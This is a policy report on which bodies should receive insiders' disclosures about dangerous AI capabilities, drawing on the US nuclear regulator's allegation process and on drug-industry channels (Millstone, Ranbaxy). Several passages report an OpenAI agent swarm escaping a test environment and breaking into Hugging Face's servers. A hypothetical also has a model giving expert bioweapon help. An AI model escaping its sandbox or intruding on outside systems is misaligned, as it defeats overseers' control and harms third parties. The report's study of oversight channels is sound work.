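# Which Institution Should Receive Protected Disclosures About Dangerous AI Capabilities

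## What is a protected disclosure, and why does it matter who receives it?

A protected disclosure is a report of wrongdoing or danger that an employer cannot legally punish someone for making. The person who makes it is an insider, meaning an employee, contractor or outside tester who knows of the danger through work for or with a company. The recipient is the person or body that receives the report. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) lists aviation, food safety, nuclear power and mining among the American industries with their own whistleblower protection laws. No such federal law exists for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

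Many statutes protect only disclosures made to certain recipients, so the choice of recipient often determines whether the law protects the insider at all. Wilson and colleagues distinguish the employer, a government body and the public, which legally includes the press and any other outsider. Protection is weakest for those who go public. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide for legislators, call protection for public disclosures unprecedented in the United States and advise against asking for it there. The recipient also largely determines whether a disclosure reduces the danger, because that requires a body that can both interpret a model evaluation and compel a company to act.

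The debate about protected disclosures in AI grew out of a dispute over exit agreements. According to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), news broke in May 2024 that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign very broad nondisclosure and nondisparagement terms or lose their vested equity. On 4 June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because they cover illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. They asked companies to drop agreements that bar criticism about risk, to support open criticism, and not to punish people who go public after other processes have failed. They also asked for a way to raise concerns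 anonymously with directors, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise, but did not specify which regulator or organisation.

That omission was central to a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the company fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, whom it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI says the firings had nothing to do with speaking out. The researchers deny that they shared confidential information outside the company. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak says that OpenAI faulted how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator the company had brought in, and that talking to METR was his job. Neither side has published enough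 for an outsider to tell who is right. But the alleged recipients were private organisations, and Bullock and Arnold point out that even the leading federal bill would probably leave disclosures to watchdog groups unprotected.

### From the insider's decision to the reply

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) found that half of the insiders in its sample first reported inside their organisation, while more than 80% made their last report to an outsider. The sample consists of famous cases, which probably inflates the second figure, but the paper cites other research that shows the same shift from internal to external reporting.

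An internal report may go no further than the manager who receives it. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which twenty House Democrats say that two employees had warned executives months before the incident that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

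Before disclosing a concern outside their organization, an insider has to find a recipient and weigh the risks. Specialists told the US Government Accountability Office, the audit body of Congress, that broad nondisclosure agreements deter people even where a court would not enforce them (*Protections for Whistleblowers and Others*, 2026). One AI employee quoted by Wilson and colleagues knew of no government channel and believed that using one would have breached a confidentiality agreement. Some insiders bypass official recipients. An Anthropic researcher went public with his fear that the technology would escape human control, and lawmakers then called for new rules (Reuters, *‘AI could kill all humans’*, 2026). Others speak anonymously. *Anonymous Sources*, a page by AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI insiders, covers 30 selected anonymous cases between March 2025 and February 2026, 16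 of them related to AI safety.

When a report arrives, the recipient records it and establishes whether it will be confidential, meaning that the recipient knows the insider's name but keeps it secret, or anonymous, meaning that the recipient never learns the name. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) offers a middle option, in which a lawyer files the report for an unnamed client and can pass questions back. Without some way to question the insider, the recipient will find an anonymous report hard to follow up, which is a serious problem when the evidence needs explaining.

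The next step is triage, the initial sorting of reports by credibility, urgency and the body competent to act. This work is tedious, and it can cause a programme to fail. The SEC and the tax authority pay awards, usually a share of the money a report brings in, and both receive large numbers of submissions that do not qualify. GAO found that processing these can delay the good ones.

Investigators then test the claim. They may demand documents, interview staff or, for an AI claim, have specialists repeat an evaluation. The insider's identity is most at risk at this stage. Testifying in court reveals it, so the tax authority tries to consult the insider before proceeding with a case that needs a witness. At an AI company, the investigators' questions alone may reveal who the source is if only four or five people saw the test result.

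At the end of the process, the recipient may order a change, seek a fine, pass the case to another authority or close it. It should also reply to the insider. The European Union's Whistleblowing Directive, as Ganz and Koch summarise it, requires an acknowledgement within seven days and substantive feedback within three months. They think people stay silent mainly because they believe nothing will happen, so a reply to one insider can also affect whether the next one reports.

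### Recipients, retaliation bodies and incident reports

The authority that receives a disclosure is often not the one that protects the insider's job. In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration investigates whether an airline or manufacturer has broken safety rules. But an employee fired for reporting the problem must file a retaliation complaint within 90 days with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Department of Labor. OSHA decides only whether the firing was punishment for the report. Wilson and colleagues report that its investigation for John Barnett, who had raised concerns at Boeing, lasted nearly four years.

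OSHA handles retaliation complaints under more than 20 federal statutes. GAO counted 891 complaints that ended in the employee's favour in fiscal year 2023. OSHA found reasonable cause to believe that the employer had retaliated in only 23 of them, and the rest were settlements. Other agencies offer less protection. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, accepts tips but has no statutory power to protect the people who send them, and OSHA cannot take up their complaints either. The SEC can penalise a company for retaliation but cannot reverse a firing. An insider therefore has to ask separately who will act on the danger and who, if anyone, can restore a lost job.

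Incident reports, which a company itself must make to an authority after a safety event, belong to yet another system. California's frontier AI law, *SB 53*, sends them to the state's Office of Emergency Services and treats employees' reports as a separate category. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the expert report that informed the law, made the same distinction. It discusses insiders under transparency, and adverse event reporting as a way to track harm after a model is in use. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, takes up several open design questions, including how government should triage the companies' reports.

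The weakness of incident reports is that the company writes them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that under the EU's AI Act, a provider investigates its own serious incidents, and providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk even propose the regulatory response. In the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah complain that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach only after Hugging Face had announced it. All three are advocates for insiders, but the case still shows the limits of an incident report, which follows an event and gives the company's account. An insider can report a danger before anything has happened and can contradict the company's account afterwards.

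### What is unusual about reports on AI

Most awkwardly, the company has often broken no law. Bullock and Arnold compare this to Napster, the file-sharing service that ran for some time before courts settled whether its practices were legal. A US statute does fit such cases, letting federal employees report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" even where nobody has broken a rule. *Whistleblower Protections* (2026) lists Congress, inspectors general and the Office of Special Counsel among the usual recipients. But the statute does not apply to private companies. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write that most states protect only reports of violations, with New York an exception, and that California's SB 53 covers dangers only above a catastrophic threshold.

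The evidence is also hard to interpret. Any auditor can recognize a falsified invoice, but transcripts of a model completing a dangerous task mean little until someone knows how the tester prompted it, how often it succeeded and what a person could have done without it. The people who can answer these questions are usually those who built or tested the model, and Wilson and colleagues note that government agencies have few technically qualified staff. Finding dangers is also a safety researcher's ordinary job, and Ganz and Koch warn that an employer may argue that a report made in the course of that job was never a protected act.

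Some of the evidence is itself dangerous or valuable. Transcripts that prove a model can help someone build a weapon may include the instructions it gave. Details of training methods may be trade secrets worth a great deal to a competitor. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act partly addresses the trade-secret problem by allowing an insider to disclose such secrets in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official, but not to the press. Wilson and colleagues add that a finding of serious risk may not be a trade secret, even if the method behind it is.

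Finally, the model may be in use only inside the company. Outsiders can see the effects of a defective drug or aircraft on patients and passengers, but an unreleased model has no customers to complain about it and no outside researchers to examine it. It can still do harm, as the Hugging Face breach showed when the agents escaped during a test. An insider may be the only independent source of information about such a model.

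### An evaluator with a dangerous result

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator at a frontier developer tests a new model that the company has not released but its staff already use. With modest effort, she gets the model to give expert help in making a biological weapon. She tells her managers, who thank her but change nothing.

In version A, the managers then publish a statement that the model has passed its biological safety tests. In version B, they publish nothing and break no clear law.

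The danger is the same in both versions, but the legal grounds for a complaint differ. The false statement in version A may deceive investors or customers, and there are authorities that pursue deception. Insiders at OpenAI took roughly this route in July 2024, when they complained to the SEC and argued, among other things, that breaking public safety commitments misled investors. Wilson and colleagues point out that this argument doesn't work against a company that has made no commitments. The evaluator in version B has the same problem, because she can point only to the danger itself.

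The subject of the example is realistic enough. McPhillips (2026) reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that Anthropic had blocked multiple accounts that used its models in ways that could support bioweapons development.

### Six tests of a recipient

Ganz and Koch list what an agency needs if it is to handle AI disclosures well, including technical expertise, confidentiality and deadlines. With the independence that the Right to Warn signatories asked for, and the legal protection without which few people will report, the requirements come to six:

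1. Does the law protect an insider who reports to this recipient?
2. Does the recipient have the expertise to judge the evidence, or ready access to it?
3. Can it protect the insider's identity, the company's secrets and any hazardous details?
4. Can it compel the company to provide information, and act on what it learns?
5. Is it independent of the company and of those who promote the industry?
6. Does it reply to the insider?

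An official reporting channel can open before rules against retaliation cover the people who use it. The European Commission opened an online tool for reports to its AI Office in November 2025, but the EU's rules against retaliation did not cover reports of AI Act violations until 2 August 2026, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus*.

The institution that receives a disclosure needs both expertise and power. Suppose the evaluator goes to a government laboratory whose biologists understand her result within an hour. If the laboratory sees models only when companies choose to share them, her managers can decline to share this one. A prosecutor could demand the test records but might not know which to ask for, or what they meant. Ganz and Koch think that having an agency with the power to act is as important as the protections themselves.

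Secrecy has to cover more here than it does in finance. An authority that protects the evaluator's name but circulates her transcripts by ordinary email creates a new hazard. The third test therefore concerns secure storage and vetted staff as much as legal promises of secrecy. Even those promises have limits, since a court may order an agency to reveal a source.

A recipient that is independent of the company cannot be one of its managers or, for most purposes, its board. Independence from the industry's promoters is harder to judge. A ministry that is trying to attract AI investment has a reason to hope that the evaluator is wrong, and she has a reason to suspect that it does, even if its officials would treat her report fairly.

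A recipient investigating a biological danger may be unable to tell the evaluator much in reply. It can still confirm that it has read her report, say whether it has opened a case and tell her when the case closes. Ganz and Koch also want authorities to publish anonymised figures on the reports they receive, their outcomes and the time taken, so that an insider can judge a recipient before disclosing anything to it.

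## How has the US nuclear regulator handled safety allegations from insiders?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects US civilian reactors, fuel plants and many users of radioactive material. Congress created it in 1974 to separate safety regulation from the promotion of nuclear power, which an earlier agency had combined with poor results. The NRC has the kind of legal powers and engineering staff that an institution receiving disclosures about AI would need. It also publishes its rules for handling safety allegations and yearly figures on those allegations.

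### From the report to the closing letter

The NRC calls a report an allegation, which its governing directive, *Management of Allegations* (2024), defines as any unverified claim that something is improper or inadequate in an activity the NRC regulates. The claim does not have to meet a minimum level of seriousness or proof, and the insider does not have to point to a broken rule. For example, if a worker reports that colleagues are afraid to raise safety problems, the NRC will look into it, even though no regulation covers the matter and it could not issue a notice of violation.

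The exclusions mostly keep routine business out of the allegation process. If a plant employee mentions a defect to an inspector as part of the job, NRC staff do not open an allegation unless the employee also suspects a deliberate violation or says the operator is handling the defect badly. An institution that receives disclosures about AI would need a similar rule for defects that safety researchers report as part of their job.

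Any NRC employee can receive an allegation in person, by telephone, by email or on paper. Staff accept anonymous reports but not off-the-record ones. If a caller refuses to give a name, the employee notes the number from caller ID and must tell the caller they have done so.

The employee passes the report to an allegation coordinator, who convenes an Allegation Review Board. A senior manager chairs the board, which also includes the coordinator and at least one other responsible member of the office. An investigator and a lawyer should attend when the report concerns retaliation or a deliberate violation. The board judges how much each concern matters for safety, decides how to check it and sets a date. Staff cannot close a case until they have either reached a conclusion on each concern or decided that they have too little information to do so.

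| Step | Normal time limit |
|---|---|
| Employee forwards the report to a coordinator | 5 days |
| Review board holds its first meeting | 30 days |
| NRC acknowledges the report by letter | 30 days |
| NRC tells the insider how an open case stands | At least every 180 days |
| Board meets again on an open case | After 6 months, then about every 4 months |
| NRC answers an insider who disputes the result | 30 days |

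If a report suggests an immediate or significant threat to the public, managers can act before the board meets.

The board's hardest choice is whether to send NRC inspectors or ask the operator to investigate. The NRC prefers to involve the operator where it can, because the operator is responsible for the plant's safety and has the people, equipment and records. The NRC leaves the insider's name out of its written request. The operator must explain who carried out its review, how independent they were, how many people they interviewed and what they asked. NRC staff then verify part of the answer, such as by checking the calculations behind it.

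The board normally avoids this route if the request would reveal the insider's identity, undermine an investigation or go to the senior managers whom the allegation concerns. Two of these conditions would probably apply to the evaluator with the bioweapons result, since few colleagues saw her test and her own managers might receive the letter. Under the NRC's rules, the board would then send inspectors. But if it judged the danger to be immediate, it would normally contact the company anyway.

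The NRC gives every insider basic identity protection. Staff share the insider's name only with colleagues who need it, and they do not reveal in inspection reports that an allegation prompted the inspection. The NRC warns insiders, however, that it may have to disclose their names because of an urgent danger, a court order, a freedom of information request or an investigation into deliberate wrongdoing. In a retaliation case it always names the insider to the employer, because it could not investigate otherwise. Insiders who will not talk on these terms can ask for a signed confidentiality agreement, but the NRC grants these sparingly and most of the same exceptions apply.

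The closing letter restates each concern, describes how the NRC checked it and gives a conclusion. It gives less detail about security concerns. If a weakness might exist at many sites, the letter restates the concern but gives no details of the evaluation or its result. A recipient of reports on dangerous AI capabilities could do the same, but the insiders with the most alarming reports would then learn the least. In a letter on an interim version of the NRC's guidance, the watchdog group POGO complained that the guidance did not tell staff to keep insiders involved between the first contact and the last.

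### Who reports, and what comes of it

According to the NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024, the agency received 261 allegations that year and 268 the year before. The annual number had been falling since 2015 but began to rise again in 2021. From 2020 to 2024 it ranged from about 170 to 270. The typical operating reactor site produced three allegations in 2024.

Not all of these allegations came from insiders. Private citizens complain about radactive products for sale on the internet, and operators, who report suspected wrongdoing by their own staff, supplied 48% of the wrongdoing concerns in 2024. But at the two reactor sites the NRC examined most closely that year, employees made about three quarters of the allegations from onsite sources, and contractors made most of the rest. Anonymous reports are among the least common. That suggests most insiders who use the programme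 trust the NRC with their names, although people who trust nobody enough to report would not appear in the figures.

Reports also cluster around new construction. Onsite sources at the two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia made 90 allegations between 2020 and 2022, far more than at any other site, and only nine in the next two years as the project finished.

Over five years, the NRC confirmed an average of about 22% of concerns about reactors and 47% of those about nuclear materials. In 2024 the figures were 18% and 39%, with some materials cases still open. An unconfirmed concern can still be factually accurate, because the NRC sometimes finds that the facts were as the insider described but did not amount to a safety problem. An institution that receives disclosures about AI should expect something similar, and a low confirmation rate would not by itself mean that its channel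 had failed.

The annual report does not trace penalties back to allegations, so it is harder to say how often an allegation leads to a penalty. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026), a post by a law firm that advises the industry, gives 71 serious enforcement actions in 2025 and 73 in 2024, but these totals cover every cause, including problems that inspectors found on their own.

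Allegations can help the NRC find problems that a small set of interviews would miss, as one case in the annual report shows. At the St. Lucie plant in Florida, allegations from onsite sources rose from four in 2023 to 20 in 2024, and many concerned a fear of speaking up. NRC inspectors interviewed 12 people from four departments and found that they felt free to raise concerns. But a specialist also led interviews with about 75 people in the operations department, where most of the complaints had arisen, and these showed that senior managers' behaviour had left most operators unwilling to take safety concerns up the chain of command.

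Inspectors returned in December 2024 and March 2025 and found no new problems on the second visit. A later NRC table shows only three allegations from St. Lucie in 2025. The March interviews suggest that the drop reflects a real improvement rather than people giving up on reporting. The NRC reached this point without the formal letter it typically sends when it finds such a climate, since it issued none in 2024.

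### Section 211 and the Labor Department

Retaliation, which the NRC calls discrimination, is one of the most common subjects of allegations. Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 forbids nuclear employers from punishing workers who raise safety concerns with the employer or the NRC. A worker has 180 days to file a written retaliation complaint with the Labor Department, which can order the employer to reinstate the worker and pay lost wages. The NRC handles the safety concern itself. It can also investigate the retaliation without waiting for the Labor Department, and issue a notice of violation or a fine.

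Someone who has lost a job may complain to the Labor Department without telling the NRC about the original hazard. When the Labor Department notifies the NRC of such a case, the NRC's directive requires staff to obtain the complaint, contact the worker and open an allegation about the hazard.

The NRC will examine a reported inadequacy even if it breaks no rule, but its definition of protected activity centres on requirements under the two main nuclear statutes. An insider who reports a danger outside those requirements may therefore have a weaker complaint if their employer retaliates.

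Few retaliation cases end in a finding against the employer. To get an investigation, a worker must offer facts suggesting that the employer knew of the report and acted against the worker at least partly because of it. Only 41% of the reactor retaliation concerns in 2024 met this standard. By the end of April 2025, the NRC had confirmed none of the retaliation concerns from 2024, although most of those that warranted investigation were still open. Of those that had closed, 83% ended because the worker withdrew.

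Before it investigates, the NRC normally offers mediation between the worker and the employer. It made 18 such offers in 2024, and in eight cases both sides accepted. The NRC believes that mediation repairs relations at a plant faster than an investigation would. But if the two sides settle, the NRC will neither investigate the retaliation nor penalise the employer for it. Its lawyers first check the agreement for terms that would restrict the worker from reporting to the regulator, which is a useful precaution given the exit agreements at OpenAI.

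### Millstone

The most serious failure concerned a practice that NRC staff already knew about. Used nuclear fuel still gives off heat, so operators store it in a pool of cooled water. During refuelling at Unit 1 of the Millstone plant in Connecticut, crews routinely moved the whole reactor core into its storage pool. The plant's safety analysis report, which sets out how the operator will run the plant safely, described a different procedure for normal refuelling.

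George Galatis, an engineer at the plant's owner, Northeast Utilities, challenged the practice. Taylor (1996), in *Staff Actions Regarding Operation of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 1*, records that Galatis and a citizens' group, We the People, petitioned the NRC on 21 August 1995. They accused the company of knowingly breaking the rules and, according to a separate NRC document, also alleged false statements and a plan to continue operating unsafely. The current directive treats public petitions like this one separately from allegations.

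The NRC's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, investigated both the plant and the regulator. According to an NRC letter on the findings, regional staff had known that the plant moved the whole core, but told the Inspector General they had not realised that this conflicted with the safety report. Headquarters staff had missed opportunities to evaluate the practice. The Inspector General found no evidence that NRC staff had conspired with the company in a cover-up. A letter to the NRC's chairman from the U.S. House of Representatives (1996) highlighted the Inspector General's finding that the resident inspectors, who work at the plant full time, were unfamiliar with the parts of the safety report that covered refuelling.

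When the company asked for permission to store more fuel in the pool, its staff calculated how much heat the cooling system could remove. The NRC later told the company that this had been an obvious time to compare the calculations with what crews were doing, and that the company had either failed to notice the discrepancy or failed to report it.

In November 1995, before the Inspector General had finished investigating, the NRC (1995) amended the plant's licence to allow crews to move the whole core, with new safeguards. The amendment could be read as the regulator rewriting the rule to suit the operator, but it also suggests that Galatis's complaint had merit, since the practice had lacked the permission and safeguards it needed.

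The consequences went well beyond the fuel pool. In January 1996 the NRC put the Millstone units on its watch list of problem plants. That September, the NRC (1996) announced that a subsequent special inspection of Units 2 and 3 had found that the company failed to control design changes, keep its safety reports up to date or run an adequate system for correcting problems. The penalty for the original practice was milder. In May 1999, nearly four years after the petition, the NRC (1999) cited the company for four violations over fuel transfers before 1993 but proposed no fine for them.

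It is unclear how much the NRC changed because of Millstone. In May 1996 it published policy statements on workers' freedom to raise concerns and on protecting their identities. But it had already published a review of how it protected insiders in January 1994, so some reform was probably coming anyway. At the plant, the company built up a programme to encourage staff to speak up. NEAC, a Connecticut council that monitored the plant, considered this programme essential to the plant's continued success. Millstone has since become unremarkable, with one to four allegations a year from onsite sources between 2020 and 2024.

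The episode suggests that expertise and legal power are not enough. The NRC had both, as well as inspectors on the site, but its staff had grown used to the practice, and an institution that has tolerated a practice has a reason to doubt the person who complains about it. An investigator outside the chain of command had to establish what the staff had known. Under the current directive, complaints about NRC employees still go to the Inspector General, and an institution receiving AI disclosures would need an equivalent.

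### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to reorganise so that it could process licence applications faster. In June he fired NRC Commissioner Christopher Hanson. In NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), Hanson says he was fired without cause, while a White House spokeswoman says that organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction".

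A year later the Supreme Court weakened the legal basis for the NRC's independence. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, it upheld the president's power to remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026), an essay by legal scholars in The Regulatory Review, concludes that the NRC is now an ordinary executive agency under the president's control. The law firm Bracewell (2026) is slightly more cautious, noting that the ruling specifically concerns the trade commission. But one of its lawyers, Scott Segal, thinks the NRC exercises precisely the kind of functions that the majority assigned to the president.

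The NRC still has a statutory duty to protect the public, and courts can enforce it. A few weeks before the ruling, its chair, Ho Nieh, defended the agency's autonomy while arguing that growing demand for power requires regulators to license reactors more quickly (Acharya, 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*). That puts an insider in an awkward position if their report might delay a licence the president wants. Commissioners who take the report seriously may now risk their jobs.

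The NRC has also moved the programme, whose staff used to work in the Office of Enforcement, apart from the offices that license plants. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Reorganization Aligns Staff to Changes in Commission’s Strategic Direction* (2026) says that the Office of Enforcement is no longer a separate office. Its allegations staff move either to the office for nuclear materials or to a new Office of the Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector, and the Office of Investigations becomes a division. *Changes Ahead*, the NRC's public summary of the reorganisation, promises clearer lines of accountability and strong oversight of existing plants but does not mention allegations. The move could help, since allegations staff will work alongside the inspectors who check the reports. It could also leave them answering to the managers whose oversight a report questions, as the Millstone petition questioned the NRC's.

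The NRC is also cutting inspections. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) puts the cuts at about 38% of resources for safety inspections and 50% for security inspections. The NRC expects to keep at least two resident inspectors at every operating reactor. But its team inspections of how plants identify and fix problems will take place every three years instead of every two, with two inspectors instead of four. *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, a presentation by NRC engineers Obadina and Siwy, shows the scope of these inspections falling from four areas to one. The 2024 inspection at St. Lucie was one of these team inspections. If the narrower version leaves out interviews about whether staff feel able to speak up, the NRC will have one fewer way to check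 what allegations suggest.

The NRC also has fewer people to do the work. GAO's *Nuclear Power* (September 2026) found that the agency had lost a net total of about 500 staff in two years, mostly through voluntary retirement. It had not used the new powers Congress had given it to hire directly and pay more. The same month, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, two senior Democrats on the appropriations committees, sent the NRC a letter asking whether it had studied the combined effect of its changes on safety and independent oversight (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026).

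People have kept reporting despite this. The NRC received eight allegations about Palisades, a Michigan plant brought back from retirement, in 2025 and six more in the first half of 2026. It is too early to tell whether the NRC is handling them as well as before.

### How much depends on licences, inspectors and standards

An operator has a strong reason to answer the NRC's questions, because it cannot run a reactor without a licence. Before the NRC issues a licence, its staff must also assess any open allegations that bear on the decision and recommend whether to delay it. No American statute requires a frontier developer to hold a licence to train or use a model, so an institution that receives disclosures about AI would need another way to make the company answer its questions.

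Resident inspectors also help to hide the source. Their managers tell them about open allegations at their plant without naming the insider, and they can investigate during an ordinary working day, so the operator may never learn that anyone complained. A frontier developer has no government inspectors in the building, but access to test records on a fixed schedule would give an institution receiving AI disclosures some of the same cover. This part of the nuclear model may be changing, since Morgan Lewis reports that the next generation of reactors may not need resident inspectors.

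The lack of settled technical standards is the hardest problem to solve. Galatis could point to a document that described how the plant was supposed to refuel. The evaluator in version B has nothing comparable, because there is no agreed point at which a model's help with biological weapons makes it too dangerous to use. Under the NRC's definition, a recipient could still accept her report but would struggle to decide whether she was right.

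At St. Lucie, no regulation specified how willing operators must be to speak to their managers, but the NRC described the problem, measured it through interviews and came back to see whether it had improved. A recipient with good evaluators could treat a dangerous AI capability in much the same way, by repeating the test, publishing what it safely could and testing again after the company had made changes. But St. Lucie's owner had a strong reason to cooperate even where no rule applied, because the NRC controlled its licence.

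An institution that receives disclosures about AI could already copy most of the NRC's procedure, including the low threshold, the review board, the deadlines and the closing letter. But without access to the AI company and some power over it, the institution would often have to write in its closing letter that it could not determine whether the insider was right.

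## Who receives reports from insiders in the drug industry?

Who should receive a report from a drug company insider depends on what has gone wrong, whereas an insider at a nuclear plant can take almost any safety concern to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines for sale in the United States and inspects the factories that make them, so it receives reports of side effects, falsified data and bad manufacturing. The Justice Department receives allegations that a company has defrauded the government, and insiders whose cases succeed get a share of the money recovered.

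### The FDA's channels

Most reports to the FDA about drug safety are adverse-event reports, which describe harm to a patient who has used a product. They are voluntary for patients and doctors but mandatory for manufacturers. Merck Manuals' *FDA Adverse Events Reporting System (FAERS) Public Dashboard* explains that a manufacturer sends an expedited report when the harm is serious and the product's label does not mention it. According to RAPS's *FDA consolidates adverse events reporting systems*, the agency used seven databases to process about 6 million reports a year on everything it regulates. In 2026 it began merging the databases into one Adverse Event Monitoring System.

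These reports resemble incident reports more than insiders' disclosures. They begin with a patient who has already been harmed. The FDA warns that they are unverified, that many are duplicates, and that they cannot show how often a drug causes an injury. They also depend on companies to pass on the complaints they receive. At Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs, patients' complaints piled up in boxes until 2005 because the company had no working safety department.

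An insider who knows of fabricated trial data or a dirty factory can write to the FDA, whose staff decide whether to send inspectors. For clinical trials, FDA's *Office of Scientific Investigations Fiscal Year 2023 Annual Report* (2024) reports more than 900 referrals in that fiscal year and more than 100 inspections in response. The office also issued 11 warning letters. But the referrals include mandatory reports as well as complaints, and the FDA does not say how many came from insiders.

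The new monitoring system will also handle misconduct reports and whistleblower submissions from every part of the FDA. This might eventually produce better figures, although the public dashboard is designed for adverse events. The few reports from insiders will enter a system built for millions of reports from patients and companies, so how they are handled will depend heavily on triage.

Legal protection for whistleblowers in the drug industry is patchy. Congress gave food workers their own whistleblower law in 2011, but it does not cover people who make drugs. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed drug companies who report suspected fraud on shareholders, and the False Claims Act protects people who try to stop a fraud on the government. A chemist who tells the FDA only that a batch is impure may not be protected by either law and would have to rely on state law, which varies.

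### Suing on the government's behalf

The False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company that has cheated the government. *Whistle-Blowers’ Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello, 2010) describes the process. The insider, nearly always with a lawyer, files a complaint in a federal court, which keeps it sealed while the Justice Department investigates. The department then decides whether to take over the case. If it does, the company almost always settles or loses, and the insider receives 15 to 25% of the money recovered. If it declines, the insider can continue alone for up to 30%, but such cases rarely recover much.

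A company that loses a False Claims Act case owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim, so the sums can be very large. The act also forbids retaliation. An employee fired for trying to stop the fraud can sue to get the job back, along with double the lost pay.

Insiders are using this route more than ever. The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* counts 1,297 new whistleblower suits that year, up from the previous record of 980 the year before. More than $5.7 billion of the year's settlements and judgments concerned health care, but that includes hospitals and insurers, and the announcement gives no separate total for drug makers. In an older count of drug makers alone, Almashat and colleagues at Public Citizen, a consumer group, found that whistleblower cases produced 9% of the industry's payouts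 to the government from 1991 to 2000 and 67% over the following decade.

### Ranbaxy

*Dirty medicine* (Eban, 2013), a Fortune investigation based on more than 1,000 confidential company documents, tells the story of Dinesh Thakur, an American-trained engineer who managed research information at Ranbaxy's headquarters near New Delhi. In August 2004 his manager, Rajinder Kumar, learned that the World Health Organization (WHO) had found apparently fabricated tests at a laboratory Ranbaxy had hired to study its AIDS drugs. Kumar asked Thakur to check the company's other products.

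Thakur gave each of his project managers a region and had them compare the company's manufacturing data with what it had told regulators. In Brazil, Ranbaxy had fully and accurately tested only eight of the 163 products it had brought to market since 2000. In some other countries it had invented all the data. Kumar told a committee of the board that the problem affected more than 200 products in more than 40 countries. He proposed withdrawing the suspect drugs and telling the regulators. The directors sat in silence, and Kumar resigned within two days.

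Internal auditors then spent ten weeks going through Thakur's department, and the company accused him of looking at pornography at work. He says its IT staff planted the evidence. He resigned in April 2005.

That August, Thakur wrote under a false name to regulators in the United States, Britain and Brazil and to the WHO. He posed as a company scientist whose employer was forcing him to falsify data. Nobody replied. Eban thinks the letter was not detailed or authoritative enough to get attention. Thakur then wrote to the head of the FDA, and an official named Edwin Rivera-Martinez asked him to join a conference call. He had hoped not to get involved, but he agreed, which gave the FDA someone it could question.

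Ten days after the call, the FDA announced that it had approved a Ranbaxy AIDS drug for children. Rivera-Martinez told Thakur that the approval predated his contact with the agency and that only proof of fraud could reverse it. Thakur didn't know that the FDA found him credible. In October 2005 Rivera-Martinez's division requested urgent inspections and recommended that inspectors collect documents the same day they asked for them, because the company forged records overnight. But the FDA followed its usual practice for foreign factories and gave Ranbaxy almost three months' notice. In January 2006 Thakur warned that senior managers had moved into the plants to produce the missing paperwork.

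The FDA passed the Paonta Sahib plant after an ordinary inspection in December 2004. When inspectors returned in February 2006, an insider had told them where to look. They found that staff routinely threw away raw data, did not investigate patients' complaints and kept unrecorded drug samples in the chambers used to test shelf life.

The FDA's response took much longer.

| Date | What happened |
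|---|---|
| June 2006 | FDA stops considering new drugs from Paonta Sahib but leaves approved ones on sale |
| February 2007 | FDA criminal investigators search Ranbaxy's US headquarters |
| September 2008 | FDA restricts imports of 30 products but does not recall those already in pharmacies |
| February 2009 | FDA requires Ranbaxy to prove that its data from Paonta Sahib are genuine |
| November 2011 | FDA approves Ranbaxy's generic version of Lipitor, a cholesterol drug |
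| January 2012 | Justice Department obtains a court-backed agreement barring sales from several Indian plants until Ranbaxy can verify quality |
| November 2012 | Ranbaxy recalls millions of its Lipitor pills because some contain glass particles |
| May 2013 | Ranbaxy pleads guilty |

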